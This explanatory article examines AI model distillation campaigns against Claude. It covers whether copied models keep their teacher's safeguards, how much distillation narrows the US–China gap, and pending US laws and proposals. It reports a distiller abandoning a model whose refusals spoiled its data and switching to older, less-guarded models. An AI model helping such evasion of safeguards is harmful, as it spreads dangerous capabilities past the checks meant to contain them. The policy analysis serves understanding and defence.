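*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the student's score by 8.6 points. Without the student's score before distillation, it isn't possible to say what share of the benefit was lost, but a model that scores 71.8 percent is still useful for coding.

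Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic because of its defenses, and some developers have had to update their software. Its classifiers block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, and customers pay for blocked requests. Anthropic urged other providers to adopt similar measures, since distillers can otherwise switch to a model with weaker protection.

### Do copied models lose their teacher's safeguards?

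Anthropic has made three versions of this argument. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer", and in October that companies had released such models without proportionally robust safeguards. The October version is about what developers choose to do before release, and it could be equally true of a model built without distillation.

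Distillation can transfer some safeguards but not others. Classifiers that screen requests and teams that ban abusive accounts are part of the service around a model, so training on the model's text cannot reproduce them. Refusals are part of the model's own behavior, so a student can learn them if its training data includes them, although even data meant to teach refusals has made some students less safe. The campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, so the data probably contained few refusals. A developer can still add safety training afterwards, as it would have to for any new model.

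More worryingly, distillation may spread dangerous abilities faster than anyone adds safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student gains general reasoning ability, but the company published no figures with the claim. The policy question is how much the student gains beyond what open models already offer. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, measure this gain and test whether distillation removes safeguards.

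One case suggests that safeguards help most in the teacher model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. A teacher that refuses gives the distiller nothing useful to copy, but this only stops the distiller if comparable teachers also refuse.

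### Does distillation erase a leader's advantage?

The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China in order to slow its AI development. Anthropic, which supports these controls, argues that much of Chinese companies' rapid progress comes from American models, so observers are wrong to take it as proof that the controls have failed. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July the company again said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation and called for tighter controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

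Lambert, in Interconnects, judged from the February figures that the effect was real but not crucial. He thought 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, and thought that many could meaningfully improve a model's later training. By comparison, Olmo 3, which he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. But he noted that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and that the best models now need reinforcement learning on a huge scale, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

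Sokhansanj likewise pointed out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three, yet is among China's strongest developers. The September figures weaken this argument. They put DeepSeek's count over two weeks at about 80 times its February count, and under Lambert's assumptions Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Even after a large deduction for traffic not used in training, that is far more than either writer was considering.

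Lambert's point about reinforcement learning is stronger, but only partly right. The student has to generate its own attempts, but a teacher can supply the tasks and grade the results, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Benchmark scores over time don't show how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' gains. SCSP used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the US agencies, the campaigns were under way while the gap was growing, though it might have grown more without them. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158, and the agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable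 5's output. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmarks alone can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

The best-supported view is that distillation helps followers catch up sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner. Lambert describes it as a way for companies short of chips to get more computation, since the teacher's owner runs the teacher. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. These positions are compatible because the follower still needs computing power to train the student, but they lead to different priorities. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would achieve far more, while Anthropic wants to restrict chip sales and prevent distillation.

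### Laws and proposals

US officials have mostly tried to distinguish unauthorized distillation from ordinary distillation. In an April memorandum, the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, while Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorize sanctions. It had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to adopt it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. On October 22, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on another bipartisan bill, which would have the US standards agency NIST write guidance for companies.

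Sokhansanj favors prosecuting those who evade access controls and helping companies share information about fraudulent accounts, with protection from antitrust law. He opposes new property rights in a model's answers. He argues that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing and research, and that a right to stop others from learning from those models would concentrate the industry further. Such a right would also restrict university groups like Alpaca's developers, not only the accused Chinese companies.

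The agencies advise US companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Altering answers carries the same risk for wrongly suspected customers as the hidden safeguards that Anthropic withdrew in June. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, as of mid-October the government had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any of the accused developers on the Entity List over it. The list restricts exports to foreign companies.
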